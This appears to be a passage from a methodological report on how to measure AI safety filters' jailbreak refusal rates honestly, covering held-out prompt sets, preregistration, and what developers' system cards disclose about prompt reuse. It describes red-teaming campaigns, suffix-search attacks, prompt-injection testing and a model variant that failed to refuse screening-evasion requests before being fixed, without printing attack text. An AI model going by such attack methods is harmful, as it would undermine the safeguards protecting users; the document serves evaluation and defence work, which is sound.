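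Suppose the company's red-teamers and an outside contractor write a total of 100 new families. Each family is one template with five goals, and no two families share a goal. A colleague who doesn't work on the filter randomly splits each group's families, so that 40 in total go to selection and 60 to the held-out set. A second contractor, who has seen none of this material, writes 20 more families.

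| Set | Harmful prompts | Source | When and how often the team uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploration | The original 100, plus all known jailbreaks | Public benchmarks and earlier tests | While writing rules, as often as it likes |
| Selection | 200, in 40 families | Own red-teamers and first contractor | Once, to compare the 20 finished settings |
| Held-out | 300, in 60 families | Own red-teamers and first contractor | Once, for the chosen setting |
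| New source | 100, in 20 families | Second contractor | Once, for the chosen setting |

Public prompts belong in the exploration set because the filter or the model may have been trained on them. Each harmful prompt in the other three sets has a harmless twin in the same set. The over-refusal rate needs the same protection as the refusal rate, since a setting can stay under the over-refusal limit by chance. With 300 harmless twins and a true over-refusal rate of 2%, the standard error is about one percentage point.

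With families of five and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so the 300 held-out prompts give about as much information as 214 unrelated ones. If the 20 settings are as similar as in the earlier example, the selected setting will score nearly 94% on the selection set, on average, roughly 1.5 points above its true rate of about 92%. Its held-out score will average 92%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, so the team might report 92% with a 95% interval from 88% to 96%. Reducing the standard error to one point at a 90% refusal rate would take about 250 held-out families, more than four times the 60 used here.

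The score on the second contractor's prompts should appear separately from the main figure, because averaging the two would give a refusal rate for a mixture of prompts that exists only in the test. If the second score is 80%, its standard error is nearly 5 points. It also covers only one new source, and another contractor's prompts might give quite a different result. Neither score measures how well the filter would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it, which requires separate attack campaigns.

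Once the engineers have seen the results, the held-out and new-source prompts become part of the exploration set, and the next release needs new families for both. If the team can't supply 60 new families for every version, the colleague can keep the held-out results secret and answer only "pass" or "not yet" for up to five versions. To claim a refusal rate above 90%, the team would then need roughly 285 refusals out of 300, compared with 281 if the held-out prompts were used only once.

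## What does registering the protocol in advance add?

Registering the protocol stops a team from deciding how to count its results after seeing them, and it lets outsiders notice planned results that were never reported. It doesn't correct a refusal rate that the team measured on its tuning prompts.

A team registers a protocol by writing down how it will run and score a test, then filing the dated plan with a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) before the test starts.

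### Choices that a held-out set leaves open

Suppose the team's filter refuses 276 of its 300 held-out prompts, or 92%. An engineer reads the 24 that got through and decides that ten of them weren't harmful. Dropping those ten raises the refusal rate to 276 out of 290, or 95.2%. Holding out the prompts kept the team from tuning the filter on them, but the team still decided what to exclude by looking at the failures. A plan that fixed the exclusions beforehand would have prevented this.

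Choosing the judge afterwards can change the result far more. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that use less common languages, the average attack success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a judge based on Qwen3. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models for bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Replacing the language-model judge with a keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Researchers often don't state their criterion. In a review of 76 red-teaming papers, Wan and colleagues found that many took theirs from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt.

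A plan can also commit the team to publishing everything it runs. Suppose a team runs six benchmarks of 100 prompts each, with a true refusal rate of 90% on all six, and publishes only the best four. Their average will be about 1.4 points too high, even if every prompt was held out. If a registered plan names all six, readers can see that two are missing.

### A registered plan can still give a biased result

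In the earlier example with 20 equally good settings, a team that registered and followed a plan to publish the highest score would still report about 95% instead of 90%. Registration helps only a little here, by telling readers how many settings the team tried.

Registering a plan in advance and splitting the data serve different purposes, and a study may need both. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) fixed each prediction and how they would interpret the result before running the experiment. To find the tenth of prompts that broke a model most often, they also used half of the model's responses to choose the prompts and the other half to score them.

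Registration also doesn't fix a bad test, such as one with a single weak attack. Gringras realised that the sycophancy questions in the original plan didn't measure a safety property, added a new benchmark in an addendum, and kept the old questions as a control.

The date on a registry shows when the team registered its plan, but not whether it had already run the test in private. In the running example, the colleague who keeps the held-out prompts could prevent this by handing them over only after the plan is registered.

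### Registering red-teaming without scripting the attacks

Researchers can register a red-teaming protocol in advance even though each attack depends on the model's last response and so can't be written down beforehand. The plan can specify the procedure, the budget, the number of independent campaigns and the rule for reporting them, while leaving each red-teamer free to try whatever seems promising.

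*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes rules of this kind. Red-teamers get a set of harmful requests and may attempt them in any order, as often as they like within a rate limit. They learn the score of each attempt and move on once it is high enough. They may use anything a novice attacker could, including other AI models and jailbreaks posted online. They know these rules before they start, so they can plan around them.

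Naming the attack in advance could even weaken the test. Chang and colleagues trained 150 small models and looked for the most effective of 91 attack templates on each. The best template was the same in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in the order of their safety-training examples, but in only 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs on the same data. These models had only a billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to commercial systems. But the strongest attack on last year's version may well not be the strongest on this year's, so it is safer to register how the testers will search for a strong attack on the version under test.

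Kaur wants developers to register the harm categories, the failure rates they aim to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before they decide whether to deploy. The plan should also state the number of campaigns. Otherwise, if a developer reports three campaigns that found no jailbreak, readers can't tell whether it ran only those three or ran ten and left out seven that found one.

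### A registration for the team with 20 settings

Using the prompt sets from the earlier design, the team could register the following:

1. The plan gives the version of the model, system prompt and sampling settings. Once the team has picked a filter setting, any change to the system ends the test.
2. The team compares its 20 finished settings once, on the 200 selection prompts. It keeps the one with the highest refusal rate among those that block at most 2% of the harmless twins.
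3. It then tests that setting once on the 300 held-out prompts and the 100 from the new source, with one response per prompt.
4. A named version of the judge, with a fixed instruction and cut-off, scores every response. Two people label 100 of the responses without seeing its verdicts, and the team publishes the judge's error rates.
5. The team drops no prompt after testing. It reruns a technical failure once and counts a second one as a harmful answer.
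6. The headline figure is the refusal rate on the 300 held-out prompts, with a 95% interval that allows for families. The over-refusal rate and the new-source refusal rate appear beside it.
7. Ten red-teamers who share no notes each run one campaign, using any attacks they like. A campaign ends after 40 hours, or earlier if a single technique obtains harmful answers to eight of ten listed requests.
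8. The team publishes all of these results by a set date, whether or not it ships the filter, and lists every departure from the plan with its date and reason.

The fifth rule is deliberately harsh, to remove any incentive to find excuses for failures. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of registered studies on a language model tuned for longevity research, has a similar rule, under which an answer the software can't read stays in the denominator and counts as wrong.

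A company that doesn't want to publish its test prompts or its filter's design can instead put a hash of each file in the plan. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The company can also register the plan under an embargo, as *What Does a Harness Repair?* did for its fourth study. But a team could then register several secret plans and later reveal only the one that worked, so the registry would have to show how many plans each team has registered.

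If the team hasn't chosen a judge, it can register the rest of the protocol and add the judge later, provided nobody has scored any responses. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing whether models treat social groups fairly, does this for one of its scoring rubrics. The researchers collect and archive the responses but don't score them until they have registered the rubric in a dated amendment.

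### How Hu and Tang's results fared against their plan

Hu and Tang ran exploratory versions of their self-improvement loops before the registered ones. On Banking77, the model's score fell by an average of 5.4 points across three exploratory runs with 16 items. The registered plan then called for eight new runs on fresh held-out items. The average loss in those runs was 0.6 points, and only four of the eight got worse. Chance probably explains most of the difference, since even the first loss wasn't statistically significant. The design had also changed so that the model no longer saw failures from its own selection set.

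The most successful of the plan's five hypotheses was that inflation would fall as the selection set grew. The hypothesis that real gains would grow with the selection set held on TREC but not on GSM8K. Two others were that more careful rules for accepting a rewrite would beat keeping the best scorer. A rule calibrated on the exploratory runs ended 2.1 points behind, with a 95% interval from 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead, and a rule that confirmed each winner on separate items ended 1.6 points behind. Because the plan named all five, readers can tell that the successful one wasn't picked from a longer list afterwards.

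Hu and Tang also published a list of departures from their plans, with clock times. These don't all matter equally:

| What they disclosed | What it does to the result |
| --- | --- |
| The plan was a dated file, and they mention no outside registry | Readers have to trust the researchers' own timestamps |
| They archived the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 of 336 runs had finished | Little, because the plan already specified the tests |
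| They tested the acceptance rules with a simpler method than planned | Almost nothing, because the planned method leads to the same conclusions |
| They added GEPA's "reported gain" as a measure after seeing eight runs | A little, because they had seen no runs with small validation sets, and the planned measure shows the same pattern |
| In a follow-up study, they added four runs per condition after seeing the first four | The combined result is exploratory |

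The follow-up tested whether a larger selection set still reduces inflation when a loop starts from a good instruction. In the planned runs, inflation fell by 9.4 points on TREC and 2.8 on Banking77, and neither drop was significant. In the added runs, it fell by 7.2 and 12.9 points. Combining the two batches gives p-values of 0.010 and 0.033, but Hu and Tang call these results exploratory because they decided to continue after a disappointing result and chose how to combine the batches after both had finished. A researcher who tests at the usual 5% level, doubles the sample if the result isn't significant and then tests everything again has about an 8% chance of a false positive. The extra runs weren't part of the 336 registered ones, so they don't weaken the main findings.

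Other researchers are stricter about deviations. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, a single recorded deviation makes every claim in the study "descriptive only". That rule is hard to evade, but it treats trivial changes like serious ones, which may tempt people not to record the trivial ones. It seems better to judge a change by what the researchers had already seen when they made it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), for example, the researchers registered forecasts of GPT-5.4 Thinking's behaviour before looking at data from real use, but found an error in their registered estimates after they had seen the outcomes. One of their two hypotheses reached p = 0.047 in the corrected analysis, but they still decline to call it confirmed.

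### Evidence from heart trials and psychology

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all 25 of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

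Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, many more trials could have claimed success. A safety team has the same freedom when it measures refusals on several benchmarks and then chooses which result to headline.

This wasn't a randomized test of registration, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the use of placebos had hardly changed and that industry sponsorship was an unlikely explanation. They also mention the argument that fewer effective drugs were in development, which could explain part of the drop. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so most were probably under way before anyone registered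 them.

Psychology has a gap of similar size. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before the results exist. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. Again, researchers were not assigned to a format at random, and those who choose registered reports may be testing less certain ideas.

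Registering a plan seems to do much less without that advance decision to publish. Among 193 psychology studies with an ordinary registration, 69% of results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 similar studies without one. The registered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. So the commitment to publish may matter more than the plan, and the eighth item in the list above may be the most important for a safety team.

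Researchers can also depart from a plan without telling anyone. Comparisons of published psychology experiments with their original questionnaires show that about 40% of studies don't fully report their experimental conditions and about 70% leave out some outcomes. Reported effects are about twice as large as unreported ones. A registered plan makes such omissions detectable, but only if somebody compares it with the report.

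### Registered safety evaluations are still rare

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. A few examples appeared in 2026, including the study of 60,112 scored responses. Chang and colleagues' study is the only one discussed here that tests jailbreaks, and it used small research models. None of these studies registered a protocol for measuring a commercial filter's refusal rate before the filter was released.

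In the existing examples, plans often changed during the study. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), which tested safety interventions on groups of AI agents in 16 languages, registered three of its four studies and filed two updates after substituting models. *IatroBench* (2026), which tested how often models leave out medical information, includes a table comparing each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. It discloses that 540 of 785 detailed scores came from pilot data that the plan had excluded, and that a planned check on the scoring never took place.

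*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a way to show that researchers made their plan before running the test. The team tried its protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on March 25, 2026, and reserved the confirmatory test for the first eligible model released after that date. They couldn't have run that test before registering, because the model didn't exist yet. An outside group could use this method for jailbreaks by registering a secret set of prompts and a judge now, then testing the next release. The developer could still have tuned its filter on similar public prompts, so the group would need to write new prompts.

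## Do published safety reports say enough to detect reuse?

Usually they don't. In a system card, the safety report published with a new model, developers often state where the harmful prompts came from, and sometimes that they kept them out of training. To detect reuse, readers also need to know whether anyone used those prompts to set a threshold, compare versions or decide what to fix. Developers seldom report this, but the omission isn't evidence of reuse.

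### One exact count in nine documents

The most basic facts are how many prompts the developer used and how many got through. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one rate of harmful answers reported with both exact numbers. None of the nine documents reported how strongly results on related prompts were correlated.

The model card for Claude 2, one of the nine, gives exact counts for prompts but not for individual responses. Anthropic reported that on 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal in four cases. By Kaur's calculation, the 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If it counted a prompt whenever any of its five responses was harmful, between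 4 and 20 responses were harmful, so the rate per response could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

When a developer gives a percentage with a margin of error, readers can often work out the number of responses. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported harmless responses to 98.45% (± 0.46%) of harmful requests with standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking. An ordinary 95% margin is h = 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), which rearranges to

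n = 3.84 × p(1−p)/h²

That gives about 2,770 responses in the first mode and 2,760 in the second, or only about 720 in each if the margins are single standard errors. The combined figure, 98.76% (± 0.29%), has the margin expected if the two modes' errors were independent. If both modes answered the same prompts and tended to fail on the same ones, the margin should be wider, up to 0.41 points.

None of this arithmetic reveals reuse. A team can report its counts exactly and still have chosen its filter on the prompts it counted.

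### What OpenAI held out for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some of the history of its prompts, not only percentages. The table covers four of its tests. The first two measure the model without the production filters, and the last measures the filters that detect misuse.

| Test | Source of the prompts | What OpenAI held out of training | Whether the prompts also helped choose a version or setting |
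| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts | Attacker models told to break earlier GPT models | The attacker that wrote half of the prompts | Not stated |
| Attacks that adapt over a conversation | Attackers derived from internal red-teaming | All the attackers | Not stated |
| Biology refusals | Synthetic data, red-teaming and production data | The synthetic data, and perhaps the rest | Not stated |
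| Misuse monitor | Production traffic, internal investigations and synthetic examples | Not stated | Not stated |

Holding out all of one attacker's prompts is a stronger precaution than holding out individual prompts, because a model can learn to recognise an attacker's style. It protects against leakage but not selection, because a team could still score 20 versions of a model on the held-out attacker's prompts and release the one that scores best.

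A score that averages familiar and held-out attackers can also hide a large difference between them. If half the prompts behind the 91.5% that OpenAI reported for Astra's cybersecurity jailbreak tests came from familiar attackers and half from held-out ones, the model could have refused 100% of the familiar attackers' prompts but only 83% of the others. Separate scores for the two groups would show any such difference.

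The biology test leaves a smaller doubt about reuse, because OpenAI says the prompts came from "held-out synthetic data, red-teaming, and production data", and "held-out" may apply to all three sources or only to the first. On the most severe requests, the share of safe responses rose from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% for Astra, while over-refusal of benign requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI doesn't report how many prompts it tested. Astra's failure rate of 0.2% could mean one failure in 500 prompts, in which case the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, or ten in 5,000, in which case the plausible maximum is about 0.4%.

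The misuse monitor is closest to the filters discussed so far. It includes classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model. The test set mixes borderline cases from real traffic with conversations that the company's investigators want to be sure the monitor catches. Engineers would have good reason to check such conversations while adjusting the monitor. If they did, the score is a poor estimate of how the monitor performs on new cases.

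In one case, OpenAI discloses enough to show an overlap between training and testing. It trained Astra to resist prompt injection by using GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and its internal prompt injection tests also use GPT-Red. On injections hidden in outside material, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Nothing suggests that the same prompts appeared in both training and testing, but the figure measures resistance to the kind of attacker the model trained against, and other attackers may succeed more often. OpenAI also commissioned tests from an outside firm, Gray Swan.

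### Prompts chosen because an earlier model failed

Reuse can distort a comparison between two models even if nobody tuned the new one on the test. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations drawn from real use, around cases its existing models weren't yet handling well. The fixed jailbreak prompts came from attackers targeting earlier models. Both sets therefore put the older models at a disadvantage.

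Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on a fixed 10% of all prompts, and half of each model's failures are shared with the other. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 50%, even though they are equally safe. A test made up only of the new model's failures would reverse the scores.

OpenAI acknowledges that the older models are expected to score low on the fixed jailbreak set, and warns readers not to take those scores as rates for ordinary traffic. Other tests also show an improvement. Astra did better than its predecessors against the adaptive attackers, all of which were held out. In a test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests meant to be refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more benign requests, 4.7% compared with 1%.

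Readers would need to know how prompts were selected to judge how much the set handicapped the older models. If prompts were included only after they succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, comparing the models on them gives little evidence of how much safer Astra is. The problem is smaller if attackers merely wrote the prompts with an older model in mind.

Earlier reports don't help much in detecting reuse. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from previous system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones. It reruns older models for each new table.

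### Fixing the model after seeing the result

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest public account of a test that became a development tool. SecureBio received early access on October 26, 2026, and tested a variant of the model with its biological classifiers switched off. The variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. SecureBio reported preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated launch candidates on November 6. The updated variant refused every request on the same task. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout.

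The 100% refusal rate afterward confirms that the fix worked, but it doesn't estimate how often the model refuses similar requests that SecureBio hadn't tried. A second set of requests, written at the same time and held back until after the fix, would have given that estimate. Readers can see the problem only because SecureBio published the order of events; the final result alone would have looked like an ordinary benchmark score.

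According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI states in the overview of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. Readers need to know whether the test that revealed the decline also produced any jailbreak score reported after such an adjustment.

Reporting results for old and new attacks separately shows differences that a single pooled success rate would hide. In red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards, OpenAI found that previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks produced no qualifying exploits on a benchmark called ExploitBench, and neither did systematic variations on established attacks. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found more jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. It then added mitigations, which it says it continues to test against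 new and adapted attacks.

### Replacing some of the prompts

Developers do change their test sets. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic added policy areas and refreshed "a small subset of prompts". For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect new forms of misuse. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because recent models were scoring close to the maximum on the earlier tests, and it retired two prompt-injection tests for the same reason.

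Replacing a small part of a prompt set removes only a small part of any inflation in the scores. If scores on the old prompts are 4 points too high and a tenth of the prompts are new, the overall score is still 3.6 points too high. But a partial refresh makes the inflation easy to measure, because the developer can publish the scores on old and new prompts side by side. Running an earlier model, unchanged since its release, on both parts would show whether the new prompts are simply harder.

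Comparing failure rates on old and new prompts takes more new prompts than a small refresh provides. Suppose a model fails on 1.24% of a set of 2,770 prompts, and the developer replaces a tenth of the set. The failure rate on the 277 new prompts would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so even a doubled rate would be hard to distinguish from chance.

OpenAI has published this sort of information about other tests. Astra's alignment evaluations test whether the model stays within its authorised limits. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its account of these evaluations to explain which ones it had built after training. Two weeks later, it updated some of them and added Astra's results on the new versions. A developer could do the same for jailbreak prompts.

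Outside researchers face similar problems with public test sets. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that commonly used safety sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts and that many papers use even fewer, in one case 40. Researchers often document their choice of subset poorly or not at all. Readers then can't rule out that the researchers dropped prompts after seeing the results, or that some of the remaining prompts were in the training data. Beyer and colleagues also found in an experiment that a model trained to resist attacks looked more robust when they tested it on data from the same set as its training data, or from a similar one.

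They recommend that each new benchmark include a small, predefined development set for quick experiments, with the full benchmark reserved for headline claims. They also recommend separate sets for robustness training and evaluation, and new held-out prompts at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. The first proposal prevents double dipping only if the development prompts are excluded from the headline score. They warn that researchers may come to accept results on the development set as sufficient.

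HarmBench separates validation behaviours from test behaviours and has a rule against tuning on the test set, but anyone can download both sets, so the rule depends on users following it. A developer who publishes a HarmBench score can at least state which behaviours the score covers and whether anyone tuned on them.

### Retesting from outside

If a report omits the history of its prompts, an outsider could write new ones and see whether the refusal rate falls. When the rate is high, this takes many prompts. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 0.5% rate. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. Kaur compares two models, but the same calculation applies to comparing a developer's prompts with an outsider's. If reuse had made a 1% failure rate look like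 0.5%, an outsider with a few hundred prompts would probably miss it.

Lower refusal rates make this easier. By the same formula, distinguishing a 90% refusal rate from a 95% one takes about 340 prompts in each set. An outsider could assemble that many, though the developer's own set may be smaller.

Finding a difference doesn't establish its cause. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, the attack that searches for a suffix, against Llama-3.1-8B with several setups that a careful researcher might reasonably have used:

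| Setup | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's template for formatting conversations, strict filtering of tokens, standard precision | 77% |
| Hugging Face's template instead | 85% |
| The filtering used in nanoGCG, a common implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Model compressed to 8-bit numbers | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

These rates include successes at any point in the search. The first five setups differ by up to 14 points, more than the inflation from picking the best of 20 settings on 100 prompts. If an outsider measures a lower refusal rate than the developer reported, the cause may therefore be reuse or a different template, and the outsider can't tell which without a full description of the setup.

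### The facts a report would need

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm, which developers would complete whenever they report that a red-team test found nothing. The entries include the exact number of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within families, and two confidence bounds, one of which allows for that correlation. Most developers already have these data and would mainly need to report them.

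None of the template's 22 entries records whether the developer had used the prompts before. The closest is the attack success rate on held-out families of attacks. A team that had patched its filter against every failure could fill in most of the template truthfully. To address this, Kaur elsewhere recommends registration and held-out prompts that independent bodies keep under controlled access. Kaur also finds that the evaluation group METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic currently focus more on whether safety extends beyond the tested prompts than on sample size or resemblance to real use.

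A short addition to the counts would let readers judge reuse:

1. **Origin.** Who wrote the prompts, when, and whether a prompt had to defeat an earlier model or filter to be included.
2. **Earlier uses.** Whether the developer used these prompts, or others from the same template, goal or attacker, to train the model or filter, write rules, set a threshold or pick a version.
3. **Looks.** How many versions the developer scored on these prompts, and whether anyone read the failures.
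4. **Later changes.** What changed in the system between the first score on these prompts and release.
5. **Replacement.** How many prompts are new since the last report, with separate scores for old and new.
6. **Setup.** Whether the test included the filter, and which system prompt, sampling settings, number of tries and judge it used.

The second and third facts matter most, and "held out" should not replace either. "Not used in training" or "not used in any choice", whichever is true, would be clearer.

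For the team with 20 filter settings, the whole disclosure fits in a paragraph:

> The released system, including its filter, refused 276 of 300 harmful prompts, with one response per prompt. The prompts form 60 families of five. Our red-teamers and a contractor wrote them in March, without testing them on any earlier version. We used a separate set of 200 prompts to choose among 20 filter settings. We scored only the chosen setting on these 300 prompts, did so once, and changed nothing afterwards. All 300 are new since our last report.

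A sentence or two would then describe the setup. A developer can publish all of this without revealing any prompts. Readers still have to trust the developer's account of how the prompts were used, unless an outside body holds the prompts and keeps a record of each time the developer asks for a score.
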